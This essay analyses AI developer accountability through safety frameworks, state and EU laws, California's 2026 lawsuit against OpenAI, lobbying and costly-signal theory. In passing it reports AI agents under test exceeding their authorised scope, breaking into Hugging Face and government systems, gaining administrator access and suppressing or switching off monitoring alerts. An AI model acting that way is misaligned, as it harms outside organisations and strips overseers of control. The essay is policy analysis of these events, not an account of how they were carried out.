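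Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably the most expensive decision, because OpenAI gave up a planned product. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Testing before release is supposed to lead to decisions like this, but it isn't clear whether any rule required OpenAI to cancel the release or whether its leaders would have done so without the summer's incidents.

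Anthropic paused in August, six months after it dropped its pledge. It had clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. So a company can pause without having promised to. However, Anthropic was responding to break-ins that had already happened, some as early as April, whereas the old pledge was meant to stop work before anyone got hurt.

No outside body seems to have ordered any of these decisions. The frameworks also provided little guidance for most of the decisions, because they mainly covered what a model could help a criminal do, and much less about agents that exceed their instructions during a test. Stelling and colleagues gave companies a median score of 6% for their planned safeguards against losing control of AI, and nine of the 12 got zero for plans to look for risks nobody had thought of.

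The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so its July grades reflect neither the attacks nor the pauses.

### Whether a promise the company can rewrite is worth having

The obvious objection to voluntary commitments is that a company will keep them while that is easy and change them when it becomes difficult. Anthropic's May 2025 footnote fits this description. OpenAI didn't need to change its computing promise, because nobody could enforce it. Altman's pledge of "employee-like access" for outside evaluators is similarly weak because he never defined the phrase.

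But promises that companies can rewrite have had some effect. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, because it needed the filters before it could release new models. That is the company's own account, though the filters do exist. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later made such frameworks part of their rules.

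Defenders of flexibility are also right that rigid rules can become wrong. Anthropic's first policy required its tests to leave a safety margin for a sixfold increase in a model's scale. A year later, Anthropic admitted that its methods couldn't make such predictions with confidence. If it had kept the rule, Anthropic would have had to either stop or pretend it had done a calculation that nobody knew how to do.

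This is a good argument for allowing changes, but not for letting a company make them alone and with immediate effect. Fire codes change too, but a builder can't rewrite one the week before an inspection. A developer could promise that any change that loosens its framework will take effect only after 60 days, with a published explanation and the consent of someone outside management. If Anthropic had been bound by such a promise in May 2025, it would have had to meet the stricter security standard or delay Claude Opus 4 by about seven weeks.

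The law only partly solves the problem. In California, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine gives companies a reason to keep their commitments, but also a reason to weaken the wording, for example by changing "will" to "may".

A waiting period could do harm if a rule turned out to be dangerous, for instance by forcing a company to publish test results that help attackers. An independent body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, could waive the delay in those cases. Changes that make a framework stricter wouldn't need a delay.

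## Laws, lawsuits and the companies' influence on them

Only lawmakers can change a statute, unlike a safety framework, which a developer can rewrite itself in a day. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on the most capable AI models. But when California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, he relied on much older laws that apply to any business.

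### What authorities can compel

| Measure | Main duties | Who enforces it | Largest penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 1 January 2027 |
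| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, an external auditor, a board committee | Nobody | None | Signed 29 September 2026 |

SB 53 applies most fully to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and took in over $500 million in the previous year. These companies have 30 days after making a material change to their framework to publish the new version and their reasons, so they can loosen a rule before explaining why.

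SB 53 followed a report that Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, the month he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) called its approach "trust but verify". It called for more disclosure by companies, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and evaluation by third parties. Lawmakers largely left out third-party evaluation. SB 53 only requires a developer to say how far it involved outside evaluators, and the developer can say that it involved none.

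Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits, which would fill this gap if the auditors really are independent. Two California bills from 2025 dealt with the problem of auditors' independence. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify developers, and its original version would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. That protection would have encouraged companies to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier.

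SB 53 and the EU's law differ more in their penalties than in the duties they impose. The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 13 minutes. The EU could fine the same company $1.2 billion. The European Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself and, as a last resort, order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. SB 53 gives no official a comparable power.

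President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it directly. If a company that signed chose a friendly auditor or ignored a critical one, the government could not sue it under the accord.

### What the disclosure rules miss

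SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A developer has to report losing control of a model if somebody dies or is injured as a result. It also has to report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The state says OpenAI lost control of its agents on more than 80 occasions. SB 53 therefore probably did not require the company to report most of them.

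The rules are also vague about models that only a company's own staff use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that SB 53 requires developers to assess the catastrophic risk from internal use and send the state quarterly summaries. The EU's code of practice, which explains how to comply with the AI Act, calls for a description of how a model has been used, including in developing other models. Neither specifies what the summaries or description must contain, so a company could write that its engineers use the model for coding and that it considers the risk low.

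Charnock and colleagues propose much more specific questions, including how long a model usually works without a person steering it, what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tried to get the model to fool its monitors. They also want to know roughly how many employees have access and which uses the company forbids. They suggest updating test scores after every major change to an internal model, or every 90 days if that comes sooner.

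They concede that the answers could help competitors. For example, if a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, its rivals might speed up their own research. They propose that companies publish summaries and give the details to regulators or auditors in confidence. They admit that this can't protect a company from a regulator who finds its practices alarming, but regulators are only useful if they can discover such practices.

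Even answers to these questions might not have revealed the danger at OpenAI in time. Charnock and colleagues define internal deployment as a model doing sensitive work for the company, such as writing research code or evaluating other models. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test. To cover such agents, a rule would also have to require companies to report how they isolate models under test, who watches them and how often they escape.

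European law has a similar gap. A recital of the AI Act, which guides how courts read the Act, leaves out models that a company uses purely for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. The Commission's power to withdraw a model from the market is also of little use if the company hasn't put the model on the market.

### California's case against OpenAI

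Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the lawsuit in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 against both OpenAI's business and the OpenAI Foundation. A year earlier, his office had insisted that the foundation control the business. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes the suit as the first by a state specifically over the cyberattacks. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users.

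The first claim in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. According to the state, OpenAI in fact deliberately removed safeguards from those models, failed to follow its own internal policies and missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. Bonta argues that this made the attack "entirely foreseeable".

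The second claim is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* summarises the state's argument that unsafe tests could do more damage to companies, public bodies and people online than they are worth to society. This claim is the riskier of the two for the state. California courts held paint manufacturers responsible for promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was poisonous, and three companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. But in 2021 a California judge rejected a nuisance claim against opioid manufacturers because the local governments suing them had not shown that misleading marketing led to inappropriate prescriptions. OpenAI could also argue that it has since changed how it tests models, so the court has nothing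 left to stop.

Bonta would probably respond by pointing to the other incidents. The complaint mentions agents that got into foreign government databases containing sensitive health information, and others that gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI also reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. If the court accepts this evidence, OpenAI will find it hard to present the July failure as isolated.

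The figure of more than 80 incidents is weaker evidence because it counts losses of control rather than confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta did not make this distinction when he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents".

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He denied that OpenAI had stonewalled investigators, saying it had briefed them several times and had identified no other incident as severe (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

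Pusateri has a point about the choice of defendant, since Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations during tests. But TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too. The charge of deception depends on what OpenAI told people about its own tests, so it is no defence that the whole industry shares the problem.

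The two sides also disagree about what OpenAI gave the investigators. The state says it received little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI may well have briefed the investigators repeatedly without giving them the records they wanted. A judge can check what OpenAI provided fairly easily.

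The state wants penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents once each, the company and the foundation would owe up to $400,000 between them. If it counted a violation for each person a misleading statement reached, the total could be far larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

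Bonta also wants OpenAI to return money it gained through the alleged misconduct, and wants court orders that change how it develops and tests models. An order could have more effect than a fine. If a judge told OpenAI to have someone monitor every test of a dangerous model, the company could not drop that rule on its own, as it could a policy on its website, and breaking it would be contempt of court.

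Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that the lawsuit might also produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side must give the other relevant evidence before trial. The public could miss much of that account if the parties settle early. No court has ruled on either claim. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reports that Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter six days after suing. The article mentions no further filing.

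### How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

No specific law required OpenAI to tell the public that it watched its tests constantly. But people rely on such statements when they choose a product or decide whether a danger is under control. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state must show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, but it need not find a particular customer who believed it and lost money.

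The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used federal deception law in the same way for decades. In 2014 it took action against Snapchat for telling users that their messages disappeared forever, when recipients could save them in several ways. Snapchat had never been required to offer disappearing messages. It settled and accepted 20 years of outside monitoring of its privacy practices.

Deception law works best on statements about present facts. "We monitor every test" is either true or false on the day the company publishes it. A promise about the future, such as OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power for safety research, is harder to use because the state may have to prove that the company never meant to keep it. A court might treat the line in OpenAI's Charter about a fiduciary duty to humanity as too vague for anyone to rely on.

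OpenAI made a more useful promise in a framework for disclosing incidents, which it published on 16 September 2026. It said it would err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint. If OpenAI has since decided not to publish incidents of uncertain significance, a prosecutor could cite the promise against it.

Relying on deception law rewards silence, because a company that never describes its tests can't mislead anyone about them. Lawyers who read the California complaint may advise their clients to say less. Deception law therefore needs to be paired with a law like SB 53, which forces large developers to publish something. SB 53 also forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and its maximum penalty per violation is much higher than the $2,500 Bonta is asking for. The complaint's title page cites only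 the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, possibly because an attack in which nobody got hurt falls far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe.

Other authorities are using the same idea. In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging among other things that they had falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. The FTC, which could bring a nationwide deception case, has opened an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, though such inquiries can take years. Myrow says the inquiry followed the Hugging Face attack, but Axios reported in September that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack.

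Fifteen states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the group also wants the company to explain itself. In Australia, a hearing has looked into the Medicare breach, in which an OpenAI agent got into a government portal for health statistics in June 2026. A hearing can make a company answer questions in public, but only a regulator or a court could penalize it.

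### No federal law, and attempts to override the states

Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December 2026. It had also not pre-empted, or overridden, the states' AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes other ways the Trump administration has tried to curb state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as pre-empted wherever it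 conflicts with federal regulation.

Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has this power. He is right about the president, who can't repeal a state law by executive order. The courts will have to decide whether the FTC's theory is valid. State officials have fought each attempt. For instance, Bonta joined 23 other attorneys general in opposing an earlier effort by the Federal Communications Commission (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025).

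The administration can still stop a bill by pressuring legislators. In February 2026 the White House told a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, which would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill's author, Republican Doug Fiefia, later defeated a sitting state senator in a primary. He plans to bring the bill back.

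In Congress, the most important proposals have come from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered their first draft in June. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of such a preemption, and he and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter against it.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version with "floor preemption", which would leave more protective state laws in force. If Congress gave companies 30 days to report an incident, for example, New York's 72-hour deadline would survive under a federal floor but not under a federal ceiling.

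It isn't always obvious which law is more protective. A state might require quick incident reports but no audits, while Congress might require annual audits but allow slow reports. Someone would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or rule by rule, and Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

Technology companies mostly want a single national standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that argues for such a standard, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The association itself, rather than an independent body, estimates that pre-empting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because it assumes that faster use of AI would raise tax revenue.

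The association's president, Matt Schruers, also argues that conflicting rules cost small businesses the most and could drive some services out of a state. This may be true of laws on age checks or chatbots, which apply to many firms, but the argument is weak against the frontier laws. SB 53 and Utah's failed bill both start at 10²⁶ operations, a scale few small businesses will ever reach. For the few developers above that threshold, hiring some more lawyers is a minor expense.

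### Supporting a law and trying to change it

A company can sincerely support regulation and still try to weaken a particular rule. Its lobbyists may be right about the rule, because they know how the technology works. The changes a company asked lawmakers to make are the best evidence of what it wants from a law.

OpenAI lobbied on the EU AI Act while Altman was calling for regulation in public. TIME obtained documents showing that in September 2022 OpenAI had told EU officials that GPT-3, an early language model, was not by itself a high-risk system. The draft that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 no longer treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. OpenAI said officials had asked for its views. OpenAI's argument about GPT-3 was reasonable, because the same model can write a birthday poem or screen job applicants, but the change also spared the company strict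 duties. Lawmakers later wrote separate rules for powerful general-purpose models, and OpenAI says it was the first American company to sign the code of practice for them.

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to hire outside auditors every year. OpenAI opposed it in August 2024. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that it would apply to any company doing business in the state, so moving the head office wouldn't exempt a company. He also pointed out that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision.

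Anthropic asked for amendments to SB 1047, got several of them and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. One of its requests was to limit the state's power to act before a disaster, and lawmakers did narrow that power. A state might want to use such a power after a warning like the Hugging Face attack, which was well short of a disaster.

Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it focused on the largest models regardless of how people used them. Several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had opposed the bill too, so it is hard to say how much difference the companies' lobbying made.

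The pattern changed with SB 53, a milder bill, which Anthropic endorsed in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. In August, OpenAI had suggested to Newsom that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with the federal government. The stated aim was to avoid duplication, which does waste companies' effort. But California would then have relied on other authorities to check companies based in the state.

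### Money for elections

Companies and their leaders also help decide who writes the laws. In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It had more than $100 million in commitments, and its main backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group says it wants one national policy instead of a patchwork of state laws that would slow American companies down. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

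Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's. The distinction matters legally, but it may not do much to reassure a state legislator deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill. Such spending can deter other politicians even if the targeted candidate wins, because they see what being targeted involves.

In February 2026, Anthropic donated $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic said it donated because large sums were already going to groups that opposed such measures. It also objected to overriding state laws without a strong federal replacement. The donation supports rules that Anthropic would have to follow, so it is better evidence of sincerity than a speech. But Anthropic is also paying to elect the people who will regulate it, and the rules it prefers may suit it better than they suit its competitors.

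AI has stayed on the political agenda despite the companies' spending. Lau and colleagues cite a November 2026 exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice of candidate.

### Subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

In 2025 OpenAI used its legal dispute with Elon Musk to subpoena documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. One was Encode, a small group that had helped to promote SB 53. A sheriff's deputy brought the subpoena to the home of its lawyer, Nathan Calvin, in August, while the legislature was still considering the bill. Calvin said in October that OpenAI had asked for his private messages about SB 53 with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. The Midas Project, a watchdog run by Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI wanted information on everyone the group had talked to about the company's restructuring, including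 journalists and congressional offices.

Kwon replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its opponents. Subpoenas to outsiders are a normal part of American lawsuits, and OpenAI had a legitimate reason to find out whether Musk, a competitor, was secretly organising a campaign against it. Calvin said that Musk wasn't funding Encode.

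Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about Musk's money, but not for the demand for all messages about a state bill, which had little to do with whether OpenAI had broken promises to an early donor. Answering such a demand is expensive for a group with a handful of staff, and people may stop talking to an organisation if they think OpenAI will read the conversation. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", adding that he might be risking his career by saying so.

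### OpenAI's call for mandatory national rules

On 9 September 2026, about seven weeks after it disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on AI safety, Reuters reported. This was a change from its position in March 2025, when it suggested a voluntary federal partnership that would exempt participating companies from state rules.

In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI supports SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as steps towards a federal framework. Once that framework is comprehensive, OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws that regulate the same risks, which would make these three laws temporary.

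The arrangement could improve accountability if Congress gave a federal agency the staff and legal power to test models and punish violations, because no state can match the national government's expertise in weapons or intelligence. But if Congress overrode state laws with a weak federal one, it would take away powers that California and New York have just acquired. Bonta's suit might survive, since the FRONTIER Act would not override generally applicable laws. Under Trahan's proposal, national rules would be a minimum that states may exceed. OpenAI could accept that, or keep asking Congress to make the national rules the maximum.

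## Criteria for judging whether an accountability claim is credible

OpenAI's call for mandatory national rules would read the same whether or not the company meant it. Outsiders therefore have to look at what a company gives up when it makes a promise and what happens to it if it breaks the promise.

### What a costly signal is

*Decoding Intentions* (2023) examines how governments and companies can convince others of their intentions on AI when there is little trust. Helen Toner wrote it with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels for CSET, a Georgetown research centre on security and technology, before she lost her seat on OpenAI's board, and Altman rebuked her for it. The paper recommends costly signals. A costly signal is an act that shows intent because a company that did not mean it would lose too much by doing it.

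Research on threats of war distinguishes four kinds of costly signal. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) sorts them by when the sender takes a loss and whether the size of the loss depends on what the sender does later. The AI examples in this table are from CSET.

| | The sender pays whatever it does later | The amount depends on what the sender does later |
|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk costs, such as building facilities to test AI models | Reducible costs, such as investing in models that people can interpret |
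| Paid later | Installment costs, such as keeping track of how data centres use AI chips | Tying hands, such as a public commitment to test models |

A company that ties its hands with a commitment loses nothing as long as it keeps its word. If it doesn't, it loses some of its reputation, or money if the commitment is a contract. With reducible costs, the company pays first and recovers some of the money by doing what it promised. For example, a developer that has paid to make its models interpretable can then monitor them more cheaply. If it never meant to monitor them, it has wasted much of the money.

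Small costs don't seem to convince people. In 2017 Quek gave 1,707 American adults a scenario in which one fictional country threatened another with war over territory, and told them that sending the threat had cost the country nothing, a little or a lot. For three of the four kinds of cost, people found a low-cost threat no more believable than one with no cost, and only a high cost persuaded them. The exception was reducible costs, which made the threat more believable even when they were low. But the experiment measured what people believed, so it can't show which signals deserve belief.

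Toner and her co-authors also gave the example of Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similarly capable product. They classed the lost revenue as an installment cost and thought the delay made Anthropic's safety commitments more credible. Dario Amodei has since said the delay had a clear business cost, because Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI (Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*).

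He may be right about how much Anthropic lost, but he was speaking in hindsight. Hardly anyone in 2022 expected a chatbot to become as popular as ChatGPT did, so Anthropic may not have known how much it was giving up. If it didn't know, the loss is weak evidence of what it was willing to sacrifice.

The delay is also weak evidence of Anthropic's later intentions. A critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. According to the post, Anthropic then released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. Even if the delay was sincere, a company's leaders can later change their minds or be replaced. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest,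 2026) calls this the "type shift problem".

### When an act is informative

An act separates sincere companies from insincere ones if an insincere company would lose more by it than it would gain by being believed, but a sincere company would lose less. Economic sanctions can work this way, according to Game Theory 101's *How can highly resolved actors convince others about how much they care*. A country that imposes sanctions loses trade, so one that hardly cares about the dispute won't impose them.

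Suppose two AI companies would each gain $50 million in sales if people believed that they monitored their models properly. Each can sign a contract that lets an outside evaluator suspend any training run that the company fails to monitor. The first company monitors its models and expects a few mistaken suspensions to cost it $20 million, so it would gain $30 million by signing. The second plans to skimp on monitoring and expects suspensions to cost it $200 million, so it would lose $150 million by signing. If only the first company signs, outsiders can tell which one monitors its models properly.

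But if each company would gain $300 million by being believed, both will sign, and the contract will no longer distinguish between them. This matters for AGI because the possible gains are so large. Patell and Guest studied how the United States could convince rival countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They concluded that sunk and installment costs would work badly because an aggressive state has the most to gain from appearing peaceful. It would accept whatever costs were necessary, wait until it had the technology and then break its word.

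This argument is about states, and companies have to obey courts and pay their staff in the meantime. Still, a developer that expects AGI to make it the most valuable company in the world could well spend a few hundred million dollars on a safety laboratory to keep regulators away. The spending would fund useful research, but it would not show that the company will stop when the research shows it should.

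Costs that depend on later conduct are more promising, if they are large enough. Patell and Guest discuss placing assets in escrow, where an independent party holds them and the owner forfeits them if it breaks its commitment. A developer could deposit $100 million and lose it if it trained a model without a promised outside review. For a company with $1 billion in annual revenue, that is more than a month's income. If revenue grows to $100 billion, it is less than nine hours' income, and the company might decide that breaking the promise is worth losing the deposit. A company that gets its deposit back on a fixed date can also wait until then to break its promise.

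A contract has further limits. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on markets for expert services, points out that a promise to pay for failures can be enforced only if somebody can prove the failure. What the company can afford and what the law allows also limit the amount. Courts in the United States and England often refuse to enforce a sum out of all proportion to the harm, because they regard it as a penalty. A developer could therefore promise an evaluator $10 billion for every concealed incident and be fairly sure it would never have to pay. The evaluator would also need evidence of the incident, most of which would be on the developer's computers.

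### How far a statement or a contract should change minds

Bayes's rule, a formula for updating a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much an act should count:

P(sincere, given the act) = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Before anyone knows about the act, the probability that the company is sincere is p. The share of sincere companies that would do it is a, and the share of insincere companies that would do it is b. The numbers below are illustrative.

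A company's public statement in favour of outside oversight reveals little about its sincerity if insincere companies are almost as likely to publish one. Among 100 sincere companies and 100 insincere ones, an outsider who knows nothing else would give each company a 50% chance of being sincere. If 95 of the sincere companies and 90 of the insincere ones publish a statement, then 95 of the 185 companies with a statement are sincere, so reading one raises that chance only to about 51%.

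A contract that lets an outsider stop a training run is harder to accept. Suppose 60 of the sincere companies and 10 of the insincere ones would sign it. Then 60 of the 70 signers, or about 86%, would be sincere.

Publishing more statements would not make up the difference. Even if ten statements by the same company were independent evidence, which they are not, they would raise the probability to only 63%. Refusing to sign the contract lowers the probability to 31%, because 40 sincere companies and 90 insincere ones would refuse. A sincere company might have a good reason to do so, such as the security of its code. The company's history also matters. Someone who starts at 20% because the company has broken earlier promises should reach only 60% after it signs.

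The voluntary commitments to the White House resemble the statement in this example because, as Wang and colleagues found, companies whose disclosed conduct differed widely all made them. They were also meant to last only until regulations on the same subjects took effect. OpenAI's endorsement of the requests from the three safety researchers it dismissed is a similar case, for which thezvi in effect put both a and b close to 100%.

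The difficulty is estimating b, because nobody has a list of insincere companies. Outsiders have to work out what a company that planned to break its word would lose by an act, and they can easily get this wrong. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that businesses may see costs differently from governments. For instance, an official might see a month's delay as a great sacrifice when the company needed the month to fix its software anyway.

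### The questions in "Who Can Say No?"

Bayes's rule is no help if a promise is so vague that nobody can tell whether the company has kept it. Rosenbacke and colleagues address this with three questions, which they want developers, investors, governments and users of AI to answer in public:

- Who inside the organisation can refuse, and who is responsible when the answer is yes?
- Who checks the decision from outside, and what can they do if they disagree?
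- What happens when AI systems build new ones faster than anyone can check them?

Under these criteria, an accountability claim is credible only if it meets four requirements. It must name the person who owns the decision, give the date when the arrangement took or will take effect, and include a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It must also describe a stop that the organisation has used, or has tested in front of an independent observer, or admit that the organisation has done neither.

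A statement that a company "takes independent oversight seriously" doesn't specify who can do what, since when, or with what results. A better statement might say that since 1 March a named executive has been able to halt any release, and has reviewed 14, changed three and stopped none. An outsider could check each part of that and might find some of it false.

For the third question, Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish two figures for each new generation of models: how long it took to build, and how long an independent team took to finish a review that it had defined in advance. Developers would also have to announce beforehand which checks they must complete before taking the next step. Suppose a developer builds a new model every four months, and its only review team needs six months for each. After two years, it will have built six models and finished reviewing three.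 Comparing the two figures provides only a warning sign, because a long review can still be done badly.

None of the paper's proposals has been tried on an AI company. It supports them with fifty older practices, including football referees, quarantine for ships and the cord that lets any worker stop a Toyota production line. Its authors chose the examples and sorted them under their own questions, so it isn't surprising that the examples fit. The authors admit that these practices are "principles, not proof" and may not transfer to AI. They are less careful elsewhere, for instance when they assert without evidence that signing for decisions doesn't slow down surgeons, pilots, auditors or judges.

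They also argue that customers will prefer the first laboratory to answer the questions, because a hospital or bank can more easily defend using its models. They concede that this will happen only if customers ask. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend. The questions are still useful, whether or not the rest of the plan would work, because a company has to say something definite to answer them.

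### A short test

Both approaches pay less attention to two things that have mattered a great deal at OpenAI and Anthropic: whether staff may talk, and whether the company can rewrite its own rule. A practical test of an accountability claim needs to include them:

1. Who decides? The answer should identify a person or body and say whether it can give orders or only advice.
2. What do outsiders see? Original records count for more than a summary, especially if the company didn't choose which ones to show.
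3. May insiders speak? The answer should say to whom and about what, and whether they risk their jobs or shares.
4. Who can impose a consequence? It should be someone the company can't dismiss or stop paying.
5. Who can change the rule? It also matters how quickly they can do it and whether anyone outside management has to agree.
6. Has it ever gone against the company? A good answer describes a case in which the company lost time or money, or had to do something it had resisted.

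Adding up the answers would be a mistake, because if nobody can impose a consequence, good answers to the other five questions still provide only answerability. The last two questions help to estimate how much a company risks by making a promise, since it risks little by announcing a rule it can soon rewrite.

The table applies the test to five claims. "Unknown" means that the public record doesn't appear to contain an answer.

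| Claim | Who decides | What outsiders see | May insiders speak? | Who can impose a consequence | Who can change the rule | Has it gone against the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public helps shape OpenAI's Model Spec (2025 survey) | OpenAI's staff | The survey data and what became of the proposals | Unknown | Nobody | OpenAI | No known case |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | The committee | Almost nothing about its decisions | Unknown | The committee | Unknown; its full terms are not public | Unknown |
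| OpenAI's former staff are free to criticise it (2024) | OpenAI | The old terms, and what former staff report | Yes, except about confidential matters | Possibly a court | OpenAI, for people who leave in future | Yes; it gave up a threat, after press reports |
| Outside assessors can examine OpenAI from within (November 2026) | OpenAI, on access | Reports that OpenAI may redact | Approved staff only, with at least two assessors | No assessor; the committee can halt a release | OpenAI can decline to renew; otherwise unknown | Unknown so far |
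| Anthropic will pause if its safeguards aren't ready (2023 to February 2026) | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The policy and some test results | Anonymously, inside the company | The board; nobody outside | The board | It led to costly filters, but no known pause |

The Safety and Security Committee has more power than anyone else in the table, but the least is known about it. OpenAI doesn't publish figures on delayed releases, and its silence is hard to interpret because either high or low figures could embarrass the company. If Anthropic or Google DeepMind published such figures for a similar body, OpenAI would find it harder to explain why it doesn't.

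The release of former staff does well on the last question, but it is weak evidence of sincerity, because nearly any company would have backed down after such a scandal. It matters more because people who no longer risk a lawsuit can criticise OpenAI, whatever the company's reasons were.

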